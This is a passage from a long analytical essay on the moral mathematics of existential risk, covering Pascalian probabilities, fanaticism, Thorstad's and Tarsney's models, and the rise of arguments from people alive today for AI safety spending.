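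Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book on longtermism, raises the same kind of objection with modest figures. He supposes that humanity lasts a million years at a tenth of its present population, which gives 8 trillion future people without space travel or conscious computers. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million lives. A utilitarian should choose this over saving a million people today, and should even kill a million people to achieve it if nothing else bad followed. Setiya finds these conclusions deeply counterintuitive, but he doesn't think rejecting utilitarianism settles the matter, because people who respect rights still have reason to care about strangers, including those not yet born. He traces the dispute to contested claims about the value of adding people to the world, and the one-in-a-million chance has little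 to do with it.

Some philosophers hold that very small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a large harm to a few. A small cut in existential risk improves each future person's prospects only minutely, so on this view the total benefit may count for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the view would also imply that a Briton needn't have fought in the Second World War and that a citizen needn't vote, since one soldier or voter makes almost no difference to any other individual. They admit that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identifiable people. Donating bednets doesn't quite offer that chance either, because the donor never learns which children the nets saved, but each net cuts a particular child's risk of death by far more than any AI grant could.

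### Fanaticism and timidity

Greaves and MacAskill take the objection about small probabilities more seriously than most of the critics' other points. They offer a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Philosophers call a preference for such gambles fanaticism, the view that any sure good is outweighed by some tiny chance of a large enough good. Greaves and MacAskill concede that rejecting fanaticism might defeat their argument, but think research on the alternatives is too new to settle the question.

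Their reason for caution is an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who connect a certain benefit to a much larger but very unlikely one through a series of small steps. Suppose the certain benefit is saving 1,000 people. Each step reduces the probability of success by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of people saved if the gamble succeeds by ten.

| Step | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
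|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 100,000 |
| 49 | 61% | 10^52 |
| 459 | 1% | 10^462 |
| 4,582 | 10^-20 | 10^4585 |

Most people would take a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives over saving 1,000 for certain. Further steps, each multiplying the number saved by ten and slightly lowering the chance, look just as attractive. But someone who accepts every step, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer the last gamble, a tiny chance of saving a vast number, to saving the 1,000. To avoid this, they must refuse a step somewhere. The same problem arises if each step multiplies the reward by a trillion, so at some point they must think that no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases, and that it makes the right choice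 depend on what happens in parts of the universe the choice cannot affect.

The argument shows that anyone who wants a general rule faces an unpleasant choice, but it has less force against people who reject only Bostrom's example. In the table, the reward passes 10^52 lives by step 49, when the gamble still has a 61% chance of success and nobody would call it fanatical. If the same small cuts in probability led from 1,000 certain lives to a 10^-20 chance of 10^52, the reward would grow by only about 2.5% at each step. The first choice would then be between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 99% chance of saving 1,025, and refusing the gamble would be ordinary caution.

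A person could therefore refuse Bostrom's gamble without being timid. Suppose they score lives saved by the power of ten, so a billion lives count as 9 and 10^52 lives as 52. A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^52 lives is then worth next to nothing, although a large enough reward could always make up for a lower chance. This formula is much too cautious, since it ranks saving ten people for certain above a 10% chance of saving a billion. But it shows that the choice between fanaticism and timidity concerns rewards of any size, including those too large for any physical universe.

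### Society's chances and a donor's

Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is that society's chances of averting a catastrophe aren't very small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles or a seat belt to drive 500, and each of these journeys carries about a one in a million risk of death. If those precautions aren't fanatical, neither is a society spending $1 billion on a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. One difference is that the small risks of many journeys add up over a lifetime to one worth worrying about, whereas a society may get only one chance to prevent a particular catastrophe. Still, governments regularly pay to guard against unlikely disasters, and one in 100,000 is far larger than the 10^-16 in Pascal's mugging.

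The comparison doesn't hold for a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the one-in-100,000 chance costs $10 billion, so a $10,000 donation buys a chance of one in 100 billion, once a slip in their figure is corrected. Their nearest everyday example is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which prevents about one death per billion trips, and they doubt that this is why people wear seat belts on short journeys. They suspect that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine their case.

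People who trust the intuition often propose ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post on a rationality forum, defends a cut-off by arguing that such small probabilities break an assumption behind expected utility theory, but admits that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A worse problem, described in the EA Forum's entry on the mugging, is that a cut-off could lead people to ignore a serious risk by considering it one minute at a time. A 1% risk per century is only one in 5.2 billion per minute, so people who ignored it each minute would never protect themselves against it.

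A probability cut-off changes Bostrom's calculation only if it applies to the chance that the action makes the difference. A cut-off that ignores unlikely outcomes would not change it, because extinction has a 19% chance with or without the action and the vast future has a 1% chance of being possible. The alternative is to cap the value of the future at some number of lives. The table applies both rules to Bostrom's example, to a society that spends $10 billion and to one donor.

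| Case | Chance of making the difference | Cut-off at one in a million | Cut-off at one in a trillion | Lives gained, cap of 10^16 | Lives gained, cap of 10^11 | Lives saved by bednets for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's example | 10^-20 | Ignored | Ignored | 0.0001 | 10^-9 | No cost given |
| Society, $10 billion | 10^-5 | Counted | Counted | 100 billion | 1 million | 2.5 million |
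| Donor, $10,000 | 10^-11 | Ignored | Counted | 100,000 | 1 | 2.5 |

Under a cut-off of one in a million, the society should act but the individual donor should not, even though the society is just a million such donors. If they all followed the rule, nobody would give, and humanity would lose a one in 100,000 chance that is worth paying for under the same rule. Voters face a similar puzzle, since one vote almost never decides a national election. A cut-off of one in a trillion avoids the puzzle here and still excludes Bostrom's example, but a donor who gave $100 would fall below it.

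A cap affects the society and the donor in the same way, because the gift and its effect shrink in the same proportion. Both caps in the table rule out Bostrom's example. For the society and the donor alike, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 40,000 under the higher cap and loses under the lower one. The two causes are equal at a cap of 250 billion lives, about thirty times the number of people now alive.

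## Is the expected value of the future really that large?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the expected value of reducing existential risk is far smaller than Bostrom or Greaves and MacAskill calculated. He grants the total view and the use of expected value, but disputes their calculations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), published in *Ethics* in 2024, Thorstad argues that they overlooked how hard it is to stay safe for millions of years, ignored the dangers that any one project leaves in place, and assumed that people would fill whatever space they had.

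*There's a typo in the title of this post*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that these are assumptions about how risk and population change over time, not mistakes in moral mathematics. The objection to the label is fair, but it also means that utilitarians can't answer Thorstad by defending their ethics.

### Ten million safe centuries

Bostrom valued a 10^-8 reduction in existential risk at 10^8 lives because 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Thorstad points out that it would take a billion years, or ten million centuries, for that many people to live, and that humanity could die out in any of those centuries. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. The cumulative risk, or the chance of dying out at some point in that time, is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

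If Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 is a cut in the cumulative risk, the chance of lasting the full billion years must be at least 10^-8. Solving (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8 gives a maximum risk per century, r, of about 1.8 × 10^-6. (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10^-6, but that would make the chance of lasting a billion years about 10^-7.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low. At a constant 20% per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 10^-969,000.

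Bostrom, who expected later dangers to be small, could reply that he meant only the danger humanity faces soon. Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risks a million centuries away. Each generation would have to make sacrifices that mainly benefit later ones, and no generation can punish its successors for being careless. If this generation runs a one in ten risk, it would take 100,000 generations with no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

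But the calculation treats r as a known constant. Someone who sees even a one in a million chance that the risk will soon drop to practically nothing must put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years far above 10^-8. So the argument is strong against people who expect today's risk to continue, but much weaker against those who are unsure.

### The pandemic estimate

Background risk is the existential risk that remains, now and in later centuries, after a given intervention. Thorstad shows its effect with a well-known estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They calculated the cost per life-year of spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes, using four numbers:

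- the cost, C, of $250 billion
- the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected per century without the spending, N, for which three methods gave answers between 1.6 in a million and 2 in a hundred
- the life-years lost in each, L, which they put at 10^16, or ten billion people for a million years
- the fraction by which the spending reduces N, R, which they put at 1%

The cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R). If N is one in 10,000, for example, the spending saves 10^-4 × 10^16 × 0.01 = 10^10 life-years, at $25 each.

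This assumes that humanity survives the full million years whenever it avoids a pandemic, as if nothing else could kill everyone. Thorstad instead supposes a total risk of r per century, of which b is biological. With ten billion people alive, each century contains 10^12 life-years. If the spending cuts the biological risk by 1% in every century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)) expected life-years. If it cuts the risk only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. The table gives the cost per life-year, recalculated from these formulas.

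| Method | Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, lasting protection | Total risk 1%, lasting protection | Total risk 20%, protection this century only | Total risk 1%, protection this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 2 | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $31 to $1,600 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
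| 3 | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Two of Thorstad's printed figures differ from these. He gives $5.00 instead of $0.50 as the top of the original range for method 1. He also gives $13 instead of $25 at the bottom of the last column, although biological risk can't exceed the total risk.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 20%, no estimate is clearly below that benchmark if the protection lasts only a century, and most are at least hundreds of times higher. At a total risk of 1%, background risk alone barely changes the estimates, because the expected gain from lasting protection is proportional to 1/r², which at 1% is 10,000, the number of centuries in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's million years. The whole increase in the last column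 comes from assuming that the protection wears off after a century.

Protection for one century seems more realistic than permanent protection, though a better vaccine technology might help for several centuries. With one century of protection, the formula simplifies to a cost of $25 × r/b per life-year. The programme is then as cost-effective as global health work only if pandemics account for at least a quarter of all existential risk, whatever the total is.

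The same correction weakens Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI less, because that estimate assumes a larger reduction in risk. They supposed that $1 billion reduces existential risk by 10^-5, which saves as many lives as bednets if 25 billion future lives are at stake. If humanity survives this century and then faces a 20% risk in every later century, with ten billion people per century, it can expect about 50 billion future lives. AI safety would then be twice as good as bednets, instead of 4,000 times as good, as it would be with 10^14 future lives. This advantage could easily vanish if the 10^-5 is too optimistic.

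### Why capacity is not a forecast

The estimates of 10^14 lives or more assume that the population stays somewhere near carrying capacity for as long as humanity lasts. This would have been a reasonable assumption before industrialisation, since populations tended to grow until food ran short, but today people could feed more children than they choose to have.

Thorstad cites 2022 United Nations figures that put global fertility at about 2.3 children per woman, down from more than five in 1965. The rate was 1.1 in South Korea, 1.3 in Italy, 1.4 in Japan and 1.8 in the United States. Demographers he cites were fairly confident that the population would peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended the projections, assuming that fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, and found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be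 born, even with no extinction risk. A rate of 1.8 gives about 30 billion.

The total is so small because each generation is a fixed fraction of the one before. Women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep the population steady, so at 1.66 children each, that fraction is about 79%. If the next generation has four billion people, the total is roughly 4 + 3.2 + 2.5 billion and so on, or about 19 billion. At 1.8 children each, the fraction is about 86% and the total is about 28 billion. A population that keeps shrinking at a constant rate has a finite number of descendants, however long the planet stays habitable.

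On these projections of 20 to 30 billion future lives, AI safety would save about as many lives as bednets, since the two are equal at 25 billion. Adding a lasting 20% risk per century would put AI safety slightly behind. Thorstad adds that if there will be so few future people, raising the birth rate might matter more than preventing extinction. He also cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that, on standard population models, a large war or famine could reduce the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would.

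The projection's weakness is that it holds one fertility rate fixed for centuries. At 2.2 children per woman instead of 1.66, each generation would be about 5% larger than the last, and after 100 generations there would be about a hundred times as many people. Groups that have many children might also make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. He is also sceptical that new technology will raise birth rates, since washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours have not done so. These are good reasons to expect a decline in the next century or two, but much weaker grounds for predicting the population in the year 5000.

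He also concedes that they don't apply to digital minds. People could program a digital population to expand, and it might come far closer to its capacity than a human population would. Someone who accepts this has a reason to care more about creating such minds safely than about the number of future humans.

### Why high risk can make risk reduction less valuable

In an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad derives a more general result from a simple model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the working-paper version, credits the model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is

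v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. Suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r.
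3. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more catastrophes, but humanity has a shorter future to gain each time. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one century. With ten billion lives per century, a 10% cut is still worth a billion lives, but a cut of one trillionth is worth a hundredth of a life, no matter how long the Sun will shine.

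If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, g, it is worth gv/r, so the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. In Bostrom's calculation the two cuts were equally good, because he kept the number of future lives fixed.

Later centuries might also be more valuable, as populations grow or people live better. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times v, surviving this century is worth v/r². Multiplying by f × r gives fv/r. Thorstad also considers growth with the square and the cube of time. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v.

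| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Faster growth in value strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, but far more for people who think the risk is low than for people who think it is high. Making every future century safer doesn't solve the problem either. If each century has the same value v and the same risk r, cutting the risk in every century by a fraction f is worth (f/(1 − f)) × v/r. At 20% risk per century, a 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century's value, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

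In these models, a higher existential risk makes reducing it less valuable if the risk is permanent, although people often cite high risk as a reason to reduce it. Someone who thinks humanity has a one in five chance of dying out each century, starting with this one, should expect much less value from any attempt to prevent extinction than an optimist does.

### The time of perils

The expected value of the future could still be very large if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase for a stage that many civilisations might go through when they first learn to make "world-altering contrivances".

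Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day to show that the value of reducing a risk depends on how long the risk lasts. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

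In symbols, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level. Let S be the value of the future once humanity is safe. A fractional cut f in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part cannot exceed v. The second part can be enormous, because S is about v divided by the later risk, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the present risk is 20% per century.

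| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

A safe period that begins after two centuries makes the cut in risk up to 1,600 times more valuable than under permanent danger. If the safe period begins after fifty centuries, it adds almost nothing to the value of the cut. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on a strong prediction that the danger will be short and the risk very low afterwards.

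One reason to expect existential risk to fall is that people may become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a child that has gained power before learning prudence, and hopes that it will become patient and united as it grows up. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail. He says that even a world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population. Reducing the risk would then be about twenty times more important to it, but for the hypothesis to hold, the risk must fall by much more than a factor of twenty. However, a world government might also stop arms races between countries, a benefit this comparison of populations leaves out.

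Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but thinks it is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of risk, because most of the risk that worries people comes from technology such as AI and engineered viruses. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that society spends its money optimally, but each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

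Settling other planets might help too, since no asteroid could hit them all. But Ord puts the natural existential risk this century at one in 10,000 and the total at one in six, so removing natural dangers would hardly change the total. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against an AI that had taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but settling them would take millennia.

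Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in 2022 and "not well supported" in the later draft. In both versions, he sets aside in a note the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by having one system manage every risk, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. But it may be the most important argument for people who work on AI. A system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could start doing so within decades, much sooner than people could settle around other stars, and could continue indefinitely. It could also cause a catastrophe itself if it had bad aims.

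Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adds a historical reason for doubt. Most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so even if those risks fade, new technologies may bring others. He still thinks the risk could settle down within a thousand years.

### When influence fades faster than the future grows

Tarsney's main question is whether the future grows faster than people's ability to influence it fades. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which he estimates would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years, with spending it on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

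The second has an expected value equal to the change it makes in the chance of survival, multiplied by the sum, over all later years, of

(value on Earth + value around other stars) × e^(−rt)

Here t is the number of years after the first thousand, and r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel the effect of the spending. One such event is a later extinction of the civilisation that the spending saved. Another is the arrival or evolution of a new civilisation that would have replaced the first one if it had gone extinct. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

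Tarsney assumes that people spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and that each star supports 300 million people. He assumes that spending $1 million cuts existential risk by very little, 2 × 10^-14. He reasons that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could surely change the chance of survival by at least one percentage point, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

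| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Rate per century | Life-years per $1 million if people settle the stars | Life-years per $1 million if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 10% | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 330 million | 12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 470 billion | 120 |

In Tarsney's model, spending on existential risk does more expected good than spending on public health if people settle the stars and events that would cancel its effect occur at a rate below about 1.3% per century. If people stay on Earth, the rate has to be below roughly one in a million per century, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. This threshold would be much easier to meet if $1 million reduced the risk by more than the 2 × 10^-14 he assumes. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate implies a reduction of 10^-8 for the same money, half a million times larger,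 although it applies only to this century.

The growth term explains why the third column changes so much. In the middle of the range, making the rate ten times lower makes the future 10,000 times more valuable, because cubic growth continues for longer. But for any positive rate, the shrinking factor eventually outweighs the growth. At a rate of 0.00001 per year, the yearly contribution peaks after 300,000 years, and 99% of the total arrives within a million. Tarsney concludes that there is some reason to be a longtermist about thousands or millions of years, but not about billions.

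Thorstad thinks settlers would move more slowly. If they travel about five light years to the next star and spend a thousand years building a mature colony before moving on, settlement advances at 0.5% of the speed of light. At a twentieth of the speed, they reach 1/8,000 as many stars in the same time, and the threshold falls to about 0.145% per century.

So far the model uses one value for each unknown, but nobody knows the rate, and low rates raise the average over the possibilities most. Suppose Tarsney is 99.9% sure that people will never settle the stars and, if they do, 99.9% sure that the rate will be above one in a million per year. The one in a million chance that people settle the stars and the rate is at or below that level still gives the spending an expected 470,000 life-years, 47 times as much as public health. Adding small chances of faster ships and of computers that run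 simulated minds on starlight raises the total to more than 10^15 life-years.

This makes the case robust for people who accept expected value whatever the probabilities, but it relies on a one-in-a-million chance multiplied by a change in risk of 2 × 10^-14, or a combined chance of 2 × 10^-20. That is about as small as the cut in Bostrom's example. Tarsney says that most of the value might depend on combined probabilities of 10^-18 or less on his cautious inputs, and 10^-8 or more on more favourable ones. A reviewer of the paper would put the chance of the starlight computers or the fastest ships as low as 10^-1000, at which level they would add nothing, but Tarsney called this overconfident.

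### A modest chance of lasting safety

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) applies the same reasoning to Thorstad. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Thorstad's objections then lower the value of reducing existential risk by a factor of 100, which hardly matters next to 10^52 lives. The second 10% is roughly the chance of surviving ten centuries with a 20% risk in each, so it isn't especially optimistic.

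The reply works well even without 10^52 lives. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and existential risk is now 20% per century. Without lasting safety, the risk stays at 20% forever. With it, the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and at that rate humanity would last about a million years on average. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts this century's risk by 10^-5.

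| Chance of lasting safety | Expected lives gained per $1 billion | Compared with 250,000 from bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.3 million | 5 times |
| 1% | 8.5 million | 34 times |
| 10% | 80 million | 320 times |
| 100% | 800 million | 3,200 times |

A 10% chance of lasting safety restores a tenth of the value that certainty would give. Even a one in 1,600 chance doubles the value expected under permanent danger. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value in the 10% row falls to about 14 million lives, and if it lasts fifty, lasting safety adds almost nothing. So Thorstad's argument refutes the claim of astronomical value only for someone who is nearly certain that the danger will be permanent or last thousands of years. His criticisms of the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are good reasons to doubt it, but not to give it a probability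 below one in a thousand.

A 1% or 10% chance of lasting safety is too high to be Pascalian, but the combined chance can still be small. If the $1 billion has a 10^-5 chance of averting this century's catastrophe, the chance of surviving the second dangerous century is 80%, and the chance of lasting safety is 10%, then the chance that the money brings about the safe million years is 8 × 10^-7. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would count the chance of averting this century's catastrophe but ignore most of what makes averting it valuable. Still, 8 × 10^-7 is far larger than 10^-20.

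The worry comes back when the safe future is vast. A one in 10^15 chance that humanity goes on to fill the Solar System with 10^27 lives adds as much to the table as a 1% chance of a million quiet years on Earth. At a 1% chance, it would add 8 × 10^19 lives per $1 billion. The largest scenario again dominates the total, and nothing in Thorstad's or Tarsney's models shows how likely it is.

Bentham's Bulldog is willing to rely on such futures. In one example, the blogger gives a future of 10^52 lives a 0.01% chance and multiplies this by a cut in risk of 10^-20. After dividing by the factor of 100, the chance of success is 10^-26. The blogger also argues that 10^52 is too low, since any real chance of a much larger or infinite future would raise the average. This is a legitimate reply to Thorstad, whose paper grants expected value theory, but the same reasoning also justifies paying Pascal's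 mugger.

One commenter on the post observed that expected payoffs usually decline as the promised reward gets larger, and raised the problem of infinite values that Bostrom had left open. Another thought the argument used to be that dangerous technology could prevent an enormous number of people from living good lives, but that it now also depends on the technology, if people handle it well, removing nearly all the other dangers and a very large population following. This commenter thought donors would find the new version much less attractive, and that it gives people who don't believe in superintelligence little reason to work on existential risk.

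## When and why did advocates begin to argue from people alive today?

In the 2000s, a few writers argued for reducing existential risk because of the people a catastrophe would kill. This argument depends much less on disputed estimates of how long humanity will last than the argument from future lives does. It became common between 2018 and 2023, mainly because people worried about AI had come to expect dangerous systems within their own lifetimes.

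### The first estimates

In 2003, Bostrom considered what his argument would imply for someone who counts only existing people, and others soon assigned a monetary value to those people's lives. Shulman and Thornley name the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote about catastrophes in 2004, as a precedent for their own use of cost-benefit analysis. In 2007, Jason Matheny reported that the usual valuations of a life would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. The United States was then spending $4 million a year on finding asteroids.

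Few people who knew Bostrom's argument seem to have noticed these calculations. Lewis (2018) wrote in an EA Forum post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, that to his knowledge nobody had worked out what reducing the risk was worth on a person-affecting view. He was answering people who thought the work mattered only if the total view was true. His average estimate was about $9,200 per year of life saved, which is poor value compared with the best global health charities but good value compared with health spending in rich countries. He wanted to show that anyone unsure about the ethics of creating people still had a reason to care about extinction, not to replace the argument from future lives.

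Readers soon told Lewis about earlier attempts. One had calculated the year before that AI safety was a better way to help the present generation than bednets. That reader assumed a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years, while Lewis had assumed a 1% chance of extinction from any cause over a century. Both counted the same people, and later disputes over the present-generation case have likewise mostly been about the size of the risk.

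In 2021 Carl Shulman made the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. American government agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that price, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so he argued that even a modest chance of preventing them is worth a great deal of public money. He also explained why he was not excited by strong longtermism.

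### "You and everyone you know"

The argument reached a wider audience in 2022, when two writers told fellow effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible, to stop opening with philosophy. In February, *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (Nanda, 2022) proposed that two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement wanted newcomers to do. The claims were that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological threats had at least a 0.1% chance. Neel Nanda worked on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He called both claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical. He wanted to leave out population ethics because each further claim was another point at which a listener might give up.

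His own ethics were part of the reason. He was highly sceptical of the total view, had some sympathy with person-affecting views, and didn't really identify as a longtermist. He also cared less than Parfit did about the difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone, because the collapse of civilisation seemed to him bad enough to spend a career preventing.

Scott Alexander made the point more bluntly that April in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 should see unaligned AI as something that might kill "you and everyone you know". Advocates were instead asking strangers to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought philosophers whose real motive was the distant future should say so, but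 other people didn't need to hear about it first.

Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves 7,000 living people on average. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million, and he assumed that the same money could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. But on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $30 million reduces the risk by only three in ten million, which saves 2,100 living people on average. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% instead of their deliberately low 0.1%, the same money saves 21,000. Alexander's claim that the two groups would rarely disagree therefore depends on the risk being fairly large, as he believed it was.

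Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to build up the longtermist community, wrote a memo along the same lines in July 2022 and published it in June 2023 as *EA and longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*. She asked colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how their movement had grown and then learning that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would choose effective altruism or longtermism as the best way to recruit others to the problem. She acknowledged, as evidence against her proposal, that she knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risk who had been drawn in by talk of existential risk alone.

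Shulman and Thornley extended the argument from recruitment to public policy in 2023. They argued that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all, and that longtermists themselves should make this the goal of their political work. In their view, a government that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that followed strong longtermist principles.

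### The reasons they gave

The main reason for the timing was that AI seemed closer. Zabel thought her proposal would have looked a lot weaker ten years earlier, when existential risks seemed less likely to arise soon. She pointed to rapid progress in AI and to stronger arguments about its dangers from more credible people, and added that the COVID-19 pandemic had made engineered diseases easier to take seriously. Shulman's outlook had changed in the same direction. In the interview *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, he recalled that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10%, partly because he expected far more time to prepare. He had hoped for 40 or 50 years, but that time did not materialise.

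Other people joined the work as some risks that had once seemed a problem for later generations began to look urgent. An August 2023 post, *"Longtermist causes" is a tricky classification*, observed that many people working on AI risk and pandemics were no longer much motivated by the long-term future.

The second reason was disagreement over population ethics. Lewis started from this disagreement, Nanda had doubts himself, and Shulman and Thornley noted that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. That is a particular problem for a democratic government, which has to justify its spending to those people.

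The Pascalian objection is less prominent in these texts than one might expect. Lewis mentioned it only in passing, saying that even small but "non-pascalian" cuts in risk could be worth paying for. Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably calculate effects as small as one in a million. Shulman and Thornley come closest to making the objection, since their charge that the longtermist argument goes too far is partly about spending heavily on minuscule reductions in risk.

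Outside the movement, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Ball (2022), in *More Longtermism*, quotes an example from the article in which climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would reduce it to 0.0001%. Some longtermist reasoning would favour the killing, which Yglesias thought most people would find odd. The risk falls by nine in a million, so the killing would save about 72,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation, while killing four billion. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, it still does more harm than good. With 10^16, it saves 90 billion lives in expectation and does more good than harm, provided the survivors rebuild. Greaves and MacAskill expect a reduction close to nine in a million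 from $1 billion of AI safety spending, so the chance in the example isn't absurdly small. People are repelled by the sacrifice, which counting only living people rules out.

### What the surveys measured

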